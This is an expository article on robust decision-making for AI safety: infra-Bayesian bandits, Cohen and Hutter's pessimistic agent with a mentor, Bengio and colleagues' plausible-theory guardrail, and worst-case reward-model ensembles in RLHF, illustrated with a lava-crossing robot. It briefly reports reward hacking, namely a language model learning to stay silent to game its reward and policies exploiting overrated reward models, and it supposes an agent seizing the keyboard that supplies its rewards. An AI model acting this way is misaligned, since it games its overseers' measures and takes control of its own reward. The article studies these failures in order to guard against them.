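The adversary can change its choice each round based on everything that has happened so far. It stands for whatever the true hypothesis leaves unspecified, so it doesn't have to be a real opponent.

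The value of a hypothesis is the best expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis was true:

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

The learning regret is the difference between $T$ rounds at this value and what the learner actually expects to earn:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Suppose the robot works for a new designer every day and meets a lava cell every day. If it crosses, it finds out afterwards whether that day's designer minded. The probability $p$ that a designer minds is always between 0.01 and 0.03 under a "low" hypothesis, and between 0.05 and 0.10 under a "high" one. Within those limits, $p$ may change from day to day in any way. The low hypothesis has a value of -3, which the robot gets by crossing, and the high one has a value of -4, which it gets by taking the detour.

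The robot can find out which hypothesis is true by crossing for a while. After 5,000 crossings, the share of designers who minded will very probably be below 0.04 if the low hypothesis is true and above 0.04 if the high one is. If $p$ is 0.10, each of those crossings is 6 worse than the detour. The total loss is 30,000, which averages only 0.03 a day over a million days.

The theorems show that an agent learns in the sense that its learning regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The 500 or so designers who minded and whose robot crossed anyway affect the result only through that average.

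### A weaker benchmark than the best arm in hindsight

Most research on adversarial bandits uses a stricter benchmark, the total reward of the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose the low hypothesis is true and $p$ happened to be 0.01 every day. Crossing every day would have earned -1 a day on average. A robot that took the detour on two days out of three would have averaged -3 a day, so its learning regret would be zero, even though it earned 2 a day less than it would have by always crossing.

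The value $V_{h^*}$ is never a more demanding benchmark than the best arm in hindsight, because the arm that guarantees this value would have earned at least that much on average whatever the adversary did. Kosoy acknowledges the weaker benchmark as a disadvantage of her approach, but it allows the reward to depend on the arm in an irregular way. Methods that compete with the best arm in hindsight need either a small number of arms or some regular relationship, such as a linear one, between the arm and its reward. In one of her examples, an algorithm sets the timing of a city's traffic lights. A small change in timing might cause a large change in traffic, so past results are little help in predicting how a slightly different setting would have done.

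Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give another reason to use the weaker benchmark. They cite an earlier theorem showing that in tasks with several steps, regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The weaker benchmark avoids this result.

Neither reason applies to the robot at the lava, which chooses between two arms once a day. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, a standard algorithm called Exp3 already achieves learning regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. The new theorems are therefore mainly useful for agents with a very large or infinite number of options.

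### What Kosoy proved in 2024

In a simplified version of the traffic example, residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The total number of trips is constant on average, but the algorithm doesn't know this total. Nobody can predict how the trips divide between the two places, which depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the total but not how the trips divide. The reward is the negative of the time drivers spend waiting at red lights, and the algorithm knows how to calculate it from the number of trips.

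Kosoy's main theorem covers problems of this kind. It assumes that:

- each credal set restricts only the average outcome;
- the restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals this total", and not inequalities;
- the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too sharply with it;
- a finite list of unknown numbers describes each hypothesis, and the equations are linear in those numbers.

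Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the evidence. It finds the hypothesis with the highest value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out part of the set. Then it repeats the process with what remains. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the algorithm earns what it hoped for, and if not, it learns something. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $T$, its learning regret is at most about

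$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}.$$

Here $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, and $D_W$ is the number of independent equations each hypothesis imposes. $S$ is close to zero when a credal set only just touches the range of possible outcomes, and $R$ measures how much the equations can magnify small errors. Kosoy proves that learning regret depends on both $S$ and $R$, so neither is just a by-product of her method. If the hypotheses are also separated by a clear gap, her bound grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

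The restriction to equations excludes the lava example, where each hypothesis is a range for $p$. If an outcome can only be "minded" or "didn't mind", a hypothesis that meets Kosoy's assumptions must either give $p$ an exact value or leave it unconstrained. She shows that the restriction isn't easy to remove. In one family of problems, the equations approach inequalities, and in the limit the learning regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the space of arms. With $D = 21$ this is $T^{0.9}$, which is about 250,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

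### A general theory and a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy dropped the requirement that hypotheses consist of equations and asked which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at all. Their answer uses a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. One version is

$$\min_{q}\max_{M}\left(V_M - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\right)$$

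where

- $\bar M$ is the agent's current estimate of how the world responds to its actions, and $f^{\bar M}(a)$ is the lowest expected reward of action $a$ under that estimate;
- $q$ is the distribution from which the agent draws its action;
- $M$ is a hypothesis that might be true, and $V_M$ is its value;
- $D$ measures how far the estimate's predictions fall outside the credal set of $M$;
- $\gamma$ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth.

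The coefficient is small if the agent can always find actions that either earn nearly as much as each hypothesis guarantees or provide evidence about whether that hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy prove that if a closely related coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and a good enough method of estimation exists, then learning regret grows more slowly than $T$ raised to some power below 1. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks too slowly.

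The algorithm makes its estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the bettor gains when outcomes fit its hypothesis better than they fit the market's predictions. The algorithm sets the predictions so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, because its wealth can't exceed that total. The market's predictions must therefore come to agree with any true hypothesis.

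A market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm in fact pays 0.8. A market that always predicts 0.9 fits the hypothesis, but its prediction is 0.1 too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The idea of a market comes partly from Garrabrant induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by having simulated traders bet on them. Garrabrant induction and infra-Bayesianism both grew out of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm connects the two by forming beliefs through a market and then acting on them by worst-case reasoning.

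The bettors' starting wealth is a prior over hypotheses that somebody has to choose. Appel and Kosoy give half of the wealth to the pessimistic bettor and divide nearly all the rest equally among the hypotheses. With $|H|$ hypotheses, the total error of the market's predictions is then at most $\ln(2|H|/\delta)$, except with probability $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 12 with a thousand hypotheses and 19 with a million. Cutting one hypothesis's starting wealth by a factor of a thousand would add only about 7 to the bound for that hypothesis. This prior therefore matters less as evidence accumulates. The choice of which hypotheses to include has a more lasting effect.

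Their framework also allows several hypotheses to be true at once. Suppose the robot adds a third hypothesis, under which $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. This hypothesis is always true, but it guarantees only -4 a day. If the low hypothesis is also true, a robot with low learning regret must earn nearly -3 a day, because the regret bound holds for every true hypothesis. An agent can therefore avoid belief inertia by keeping a vacuous credal set on its list alongside narrower hypotheses and relying on the narrower ones for as long as they fit the evidence.

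Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. For Kosoy's linear problems, they again get learning regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, but the bound now grows in proportion to $D_Z$ rather than $D_Z^2$. The second case is a multi-step task that restarts after each episode, where the adversary also influences how the state changes. Their bound for this case grows as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. For a million episodes, this reduces the part that depends on $T$ from 10,000 to 1,000.

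### How much computation learning takes

None of these bounds limits an algorithm's computation time. Kosoy and Pathak looked for cases that can be solved in polynomial time. They found one in which the arms form a ball, the possible outcomes form another ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations.

The algorithm stores an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome it currently treats as possible. The ellipsoid is tiny at first. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner picks the arm with the best worst-case reward among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, plays it for a block of rounds, and averages the results. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there can't be many of them. The learner never has to discover the whole credal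 set, because possibilities that the adversary never uses don't harm it.

With fixed-length blocks, this gives learning regret of about $T^{2/3}$. The better version checks the evidence after every outcome and ends a block as soon as the arm looks disappointing, which reduces learning regret to about $\sqrt{T}$. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$ when they gave it their notes.

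Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list of results) instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general shape with flat faces instead of a ball.
- The equations also involve products with the arm, so that they are linear in the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis separately.

The change to a simplex is a serious limitation, because most people would describe an uncertain event as a finite list of outcomes. In all three cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't find the best arm efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard. These results are about the hardest problems of each kind, so they don't rule out methods that work well on typical ones.

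### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems of this kind. In their main test, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a reward of -1,000, which never happens in a "safe" world.

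The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents give a risky world a definite prior probability. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's total regret against the best policy for an agent that knew everything about the world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
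|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Bayesian agents that explored more, by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their posterior, did hardly better when their prior was wrong. Their median regret was 595.2.

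The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off on each pull. The trapped arm is then worth $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$ per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. In a safe world, choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm in a risky world and 99 pulls of the worse arm in a safe one.

With these numbers, the rewards in the trap bandit are a tenth of those in the lava crossing, so the threshold is the same. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, it should choose that arm only if its probability of a risky world is below 4%. The prior of 1% was below this threshold, so it favoured the riskier arm. A prior of 10% would have led to the safer arm, even though it is also far from the true share of risky worlds, 99%. Aryal and colleagues didn't test any prior between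 1% and 99%, so the experiment shows the danger of a confidently mistaken prior, not of priors in general.

Their other bandit supports this reading. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm because its lowest possible probability is higher. That limits the agent's regret to 0.3 per step, while an agent that always picked the first arm could have a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm, but they point out that such an agent needs a prior, which the stated limits don't supply.

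They also acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. In a safe world it keeps earning 0.4 less per pull than it could, because it avoids the only arm from which it could learn that the world is safe. By Kosoy's benchmark this would hardly count as regret. If a single hypothesis allows both safe and risky worlds, an agent can guarantee at most 0.3 per pull, and the infra-Bayesian agent earns about that.

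### What would have to change for unknown rewards?

In the robust bandit, the learner is uncertain about outcomes but can always calculate the reward of an outcome it has seen. The robot at the lava, by contrast, knows what will happen if it crosses but not what that is worth to its designer.

Suppose the robot works for one designer, meets lava $T$ times, and never sees anything that depends on whether she minds. It must therefore cross equally often whether or not she minds. Each round repeats the single choice under minimax regret, where randomising could reduce the largest expected regret to 3.84 but no lower. Over $T$ rounds the worst-case learning regret is at least $3.84T$, so learning regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is impossible.

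One remedy is to show the robot its reward after each round. The reward is then part of the outcome, and the theorems can apply. But the robot has to learn about lava by crossing it. Kosoy's algorithm would cross at the first opportunity, because it acts on the hypothesis with the highest value, which is "she doesn't mind" (0) rather than "she minds" (-4). An infra-Bayesian learner is cautious about whatever a single hypothesis leaves open, but it can be optimistic when choosing between hypotheses.

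This optimism does little harm in a bandit, because a loss of 96 from one bad crossing is negligible over a million rounds. But this reasoning requires further rounds in which to recover. That holds in bandits, which have no lasting state, and in Appel and Kosoy's tasks, which restart after every episode. If lava destroys the robot or causes other irreversible harm, low average regret over later rounds does not make up for it.

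The robot could instead learn from what the designer says. It would need an extra arm for asking her, and each hypothesis would need its own reward function and a credal set for her answers. Suppose a designer who minds approves a crossing at most 20% of the time, and one who doesn't mind approves at least 60% of the time. The robot can tell them apart by asking repeatedly, even if the exact rates keep changing. But if the limits were "at most 50%" and "at least 40%", either kind of designer could approve 45% of the time forever, and the robot would be back to losing 3.84 per round. This approach would therefore replace the assumption that the robot knows its reward function with an assumption about how the designer's answers relate to what she wants. Kosoy and Pathak's theorems don't extend to this case. They mention a field called partial monitoring, in which the learner's observations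 need not reveal its reward, but that field measures regret against a different benchmark.

The robot's programmer would also have to decide whether "the designer minds lava" and "the designer doesn't mind lava" are separate hypotheses or a single hypothesis that allows both. If they are separate, learning regret compares the robot's reward under each hypothesis with that hypothesis's value. The zero point of each reward function then cancels, as with minimax regret, but its scale doesn't. If a single hypothesis allows both, the zero point matters again. With the original numbers, that hypothesis has a value of -4, so a robot that always takes the detour has no learning regret, even if its designer never minded lava.

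### Kosoy's proposal for inferring goals

Kosoy and Pathak describe their theorems as a small step towards AI systems that act in their users' interests when each side has only partial information about the other's behaviour and goals. Kosoy's wider research programme includes a separate proposal for how an AI system could work out its user's goals. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a 2021 theory whose hypotheses describe both the physical world and the computations running in it. The system could use these hypotheses to look for the computation that is its user, then work out what goal that computation pursues.

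In a version from 2022 called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the weight of a candidate goal $U$ is, in outline,

$$\text{weight}(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\left[\pi \text{ does at least as well as the user by } U\right]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, and $\pi$ is a randomly drawn policy. A goal gets more weight if it is simple and if few random policies would achieve it as well as the user does. The numerator is a single prior over goals, which favours simple ones. The proposal uses sets of beliefs for the physical world and its computations, but not for what the user wants.

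If the AI system knew the user's computation well enough to predict what she would do on meeting lava, it could use the denominator to tell whether she minds lava. But if everything it knows about her fits both goals equally well, the denominators are the same and only the lengths of the programs matter. If "minds lava" takes 4 more bits to write than "doesn't mind lava", the odds that she minds are 1 to 16, so $p$ is about 0.059 and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour. If it takes 5 more bits, $p$ is about 0.030 and the robot crosses. The number of bits depends on which programming language someone chooses.

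## Can the worst case be limited to plausible hypotheses?

A programmer could keep a single prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have the agent plan for the worst case only among hypotheses that still have a reasonable posterior probability. The agent would then ignore absurd possibilities and grow less cautious as evidence counted against the remaining ones. The alpha cut also removes members from a set, but only based on how well they predicted the evidence, while this approach also takes the prior into account.

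### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a reinforcement learner on these lines. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history. The agent starts with a prior over a countable list of world-models and sees its reward at every step. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. It then follows the policy

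$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of world-models it took and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the only hypotheses in the lava crossing are "minds lava", with probability 0.01, and "doesn't mind lava", with probability 0.99. If $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains only the second hypothesis, so the robot crosses. If $\beta = 0.995$, a probability of 0.99 isn't enough, so the robot adds "minds lava" to the set and takes the detour.

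| Prior $p$ | Expected reward | Pessimistic, $\beta = 0.95$ | Pessimistic, $\beta = 0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | cross | cross | cross |
| 0.01 | cross | cross | detour |
| 0.045 | detour | cross | detour |
| 0.10 | detour | detour | detour |

The threshold for $p$ is now $1-\beta$, which doesn't depend on what is at stake. With $p = 0.045$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the robot would cross even if it could lose a million by doing so. With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.995$, it would take the detour even if that lost 99. A high $\beta$ makes more programmers' robots choose the same route, since at $\beta = 0.995$ those with priors of 0.01 and 0.10 both take the detour. But two robots whose programmers' priors fall on either side of 0.005 would still choose different routes.

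An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that people already trust. Before each action, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

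Suppose we rescale the lava rewards so that -100 becomes just above 0 and 0 becomes 1. The detour is then worth 0.96, which is the worst-case value for the robot with $\beta = 0.995$. If the robot draws "doesn't mind lava" and a mentor who crosses, the mentor would earn 0.04 more. The robot defers if this difference exceeds a random amount between 0 and 2, which happens 2% of the time after such a draw. If the mentor then crosses, the robot sees the reward and learns whether the designer minds. If the mentor takes the detour, the robot learns nothing about lava, because it uses the mentor's choices only to predict the mentor, not as evidence about rewards.

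### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their performance theorem shows that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls to zero. This works because, for every world-model, either its predictions about the results of the actions the agent takes converge to those of the true model, or its posterior probability falls to zero. The agent can also outdo its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

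The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that a bound on learning regret is impossible in environments this general, because an agent may fall into a trap it can't leave. They cite earlier work by Kosoy that does give such a bound, for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models in a simpler kind of environment. The theorem also compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, so a robot that had already wrecked itself in lava would satisfy it, since the mentor could do no better from there.

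Their safety theorem addresses this gap. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as the robot driving onto lava. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$. The proof imagines a second world-model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of zero for ever. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, which is $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor.

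The designer doesn't need to describe $E$ or even think of it. Training without lava can't refute the hypothesis that lava ruins everything, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the first crossing to its mentor. But the same reasoning applies to harmless novelties, so the robot would also refuse to be the first to enter the golden cell.

The prior determines which events a given $\beta$ covers, because $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. Under a prior that favours simple world-models, this probability is lower for events that take longer to describe, so a complicated disaster needs a higher $\beta$ than a simple one. Raising $\beta$ to cover the complicated disaster also stops the agent from being the first to do many simpler things, harmful or not.

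Both theorems assume that the true world-model is on the agent's list (realizability). The safety theorem also needs $\mu_E$ to be on the list, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The rewards the agent actually receives must stay above zero. The safety theorem places no limits on what the mentor does.

Even when the agent observes its reward, its goal can remain uncertain because world-models can disagree about what the reward measures. In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators type in its rewards. Under one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types at the keyboard, and under another it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models assigns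 seizing it a value no higher than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter.

### Keeping the true theory in the set

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use plausible hypotheses to build a guardrail that blocks an action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member would never understate the danger, but it would let one eccentric member block every action. The guardrail therefore uses only the estimates from theories that remain plausible.

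The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. In the lava example, the theory "minds lava" gives harm from crossing a probability of 1, so the guardrail blocks the crossing as long as that theory is kept.

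The main theorem is that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guardrail does not underestimate the risk as long as the true theory is in the set.

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which on average never increases. Suppose the designer does mind lava, and the robot starts with $p = 0.01$, so the reciprocal is 100. The robot then checks whether she has left a hot stove unfenced, which has a probability of 0.2 if she minds lava and 0.6 if she doesn't. If the stove is unfenced, the posterior falls to about 0.0034 and the reciprocal rises to 298. If the stove is fenced, the reciprocal falls to 50.5. Since she does mind, the average is

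$$0.2 \times 298 + 0.8 \times 50.5 = 100.$$

A non-negative supermartingale is a quantity that never goes below zero and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share price. If the chance were higher, an investor could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling once the price had risen that far, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. For the robot with $\delta = 0.01$, the reciprocal of the truth's posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10,000, so the posterior stays above 0.0001 with a probability of at least 99%, however many observations the robot makes.

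Bengio and colleagues show that this limit can't be improved in general. Suppose the first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and is certain under its only rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. When that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior probability falls to roughly $\delta$ times its prior (for a small prior), and no later observation can raise it.

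They also prove a result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In that case the posterior converges on the truth, so a simpler rule eventually gives a valid bound, but nobody can tell from the theorem when the bound becomes valid.

### How small the cut-off must be

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of losing it. Then

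$$\alpha < 0.01 \times 0.000001 = 10^{-8},$$

or one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter's formula leads to the same arithmetic. If $\mu_E$ has a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999.

With a cut-off this low, a theory with little more than a hundred-millionth of the posterior can block an action. If the leading theory has a probability of one half, the set could contain up to about 70 million theories. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set, so its estimate may be close to 1 for actions that are quite safe. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cut-off, but that bound is even looser. With the same figures, if a theory with a posterior of 0.5 gives harm a probability of 0.001, the bound on the probability of harm is at least 50,000.

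One in a million is also a high prior to assume for the true theory. If a theory's prior halves with each bit of the program that describes it, one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. A theory that takes 1,000 bits has a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and its cut-off would have to be below $10^{-303}$. Nobody knows in advance which theory is true, so the programmer has to guess how low its prior might be.

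Even so, a robot with a tiny cut-off can learn, unlike one with a vacuous belief. Suppose "minds lava" starts at probability 0.01 and the robot keeps seeing signs that are three times as probable if she doesn't mind. After 13 signs, the theory's probability falls below $10^{-8}$ and the guardrail lets the robot cross.

Cohen and Hutter suggest making the true world-model's prior less of an obstacle by letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. Suppose this leaves the robot sure of everything except whether the designer minds lava, to which it gives probability $p = 0.01$. If the designer does mind, the cut-off need only be below 0.0001, which is far more practical. But this figure depends on the lava prior, which the training did not change. If a second programmer had started with $p = 0.00001$ and used a cut-off of 0.0001,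 his robot would have dropped the "minds lava" hypothesis before it saw any evidence.

The set also depends on how finely the programmer divides the theories. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the guardrail keeps "minds lava", which has a probability of 0.01. If he splits that theory into ten equally probable versions that differ in what else she minds, each has a probability of 0.001 and the guardrail drops them all. The robot may then cross, although its total probability that she minds lava hasn't changed.

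### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and its average reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list have a 1. The agent is given the arms' features and starts with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible hidden lists. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps. Each guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a chosen limit.

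The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when the risk limit was strict, but allowed many when it was looser.

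The uniform prior gives the true list a probability of 1/1,024, so a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001. The theorem gives no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.001. For larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated that risk.

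These results don't show that worst-case reasoning has an advantage over averaging, but the test favours averaging. The program drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the agent's prior was correct. Worst-case reasoning should help most when the prior is wrong, which this experiment doesn't test.

### Later work and attempts to make it practical

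Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computing the plausible set is harder than computing the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the networks' mistakes. They also hope for bounds that work with partial explanations, since a complete theory of the world is too large to handle. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are similarly partial.

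*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the plausible set to imitation. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. In one experiment, a model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Training exploited the small probability that the base model gave to silence, and the teacher learned to stay silent much of the time. The student often stayed silent in response, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to those of the most heavily optimised version 88.7% of the time.

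The proposed remedy gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and the robot asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model has the demonstrator always taking the detour, and another has her crossing the lava half the time. The robot then crosses with probability 0, takes the detour with probability 0.5, and asks for help with probability 0.5. If the true model is in the set, the robot never does anything the demonstrator would never do. The paper reports no test of this remedy, because it was still unclear how to compute it for realistic models. A group of separately trained models might serve as the plausible set, but where mistakes could be catastrophic, someone would first have to show that the group covered every hypothesis that matters.

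Designs for a "Scientist AI", which would predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, rely on the posterior itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that keeping a posterior over competing theories protects against overconfident and harmful predictions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that approximates this posterior and withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the system is unlikely to end up underestimating harm in a coordinated way.

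That guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. Their guardrail is more like the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment than the one based on the worst plausible theory. A perfect predictor trained on data without lava would put the risk of crossing lava at 0.01 under one programmer's prior and 0.10 under another's, and both answers would meet their definition of honesty.

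## Does planning for the worst of several reward models work for language models?

Developers of language models can't list every plausible reward function, but they can train several reward models on the same human feedback and plan for the worst of them. This applies the maxmin rule to a small set of candidate rewards. Researchers have tried it on real text since 2023, with mixed results.

### How optimisation exploits a reward model

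To build a reward model, developers show people a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and ask which is better. They then fit a neural network $r$ to the answers, assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, and it learns to write responses with high scores. Best-of-n sampling instead draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score.

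Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, and a harder search finds more of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they found that the gold score first rises with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point and then declines. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the policy's responses have changed. To limit the decline, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which is a multiple of this distance, from the reward.

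### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A developer with several reward models can score each response by the models' mean score, their minimum score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose a language model plans the robot's route at the lava, and five reward models all score the detour at -4. The table shows the combined score for crossing under each rule, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

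| Five scores for crossing | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, -100 | -20 | -100 | -36 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean acts like a single prior, with $p = 0.2$ in the first row and $p = 0$ in the second. All three rules lead to a detour in the first row and a crossing in the second. If only one reward model scored crossing at -100, the mean and the minimum would lead to different routes only in an ensemble of more than 25 models.

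Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An adversary replaces the ensemble's distribution of scores, $P$, with a worse one, $Q$, but pays for the change:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

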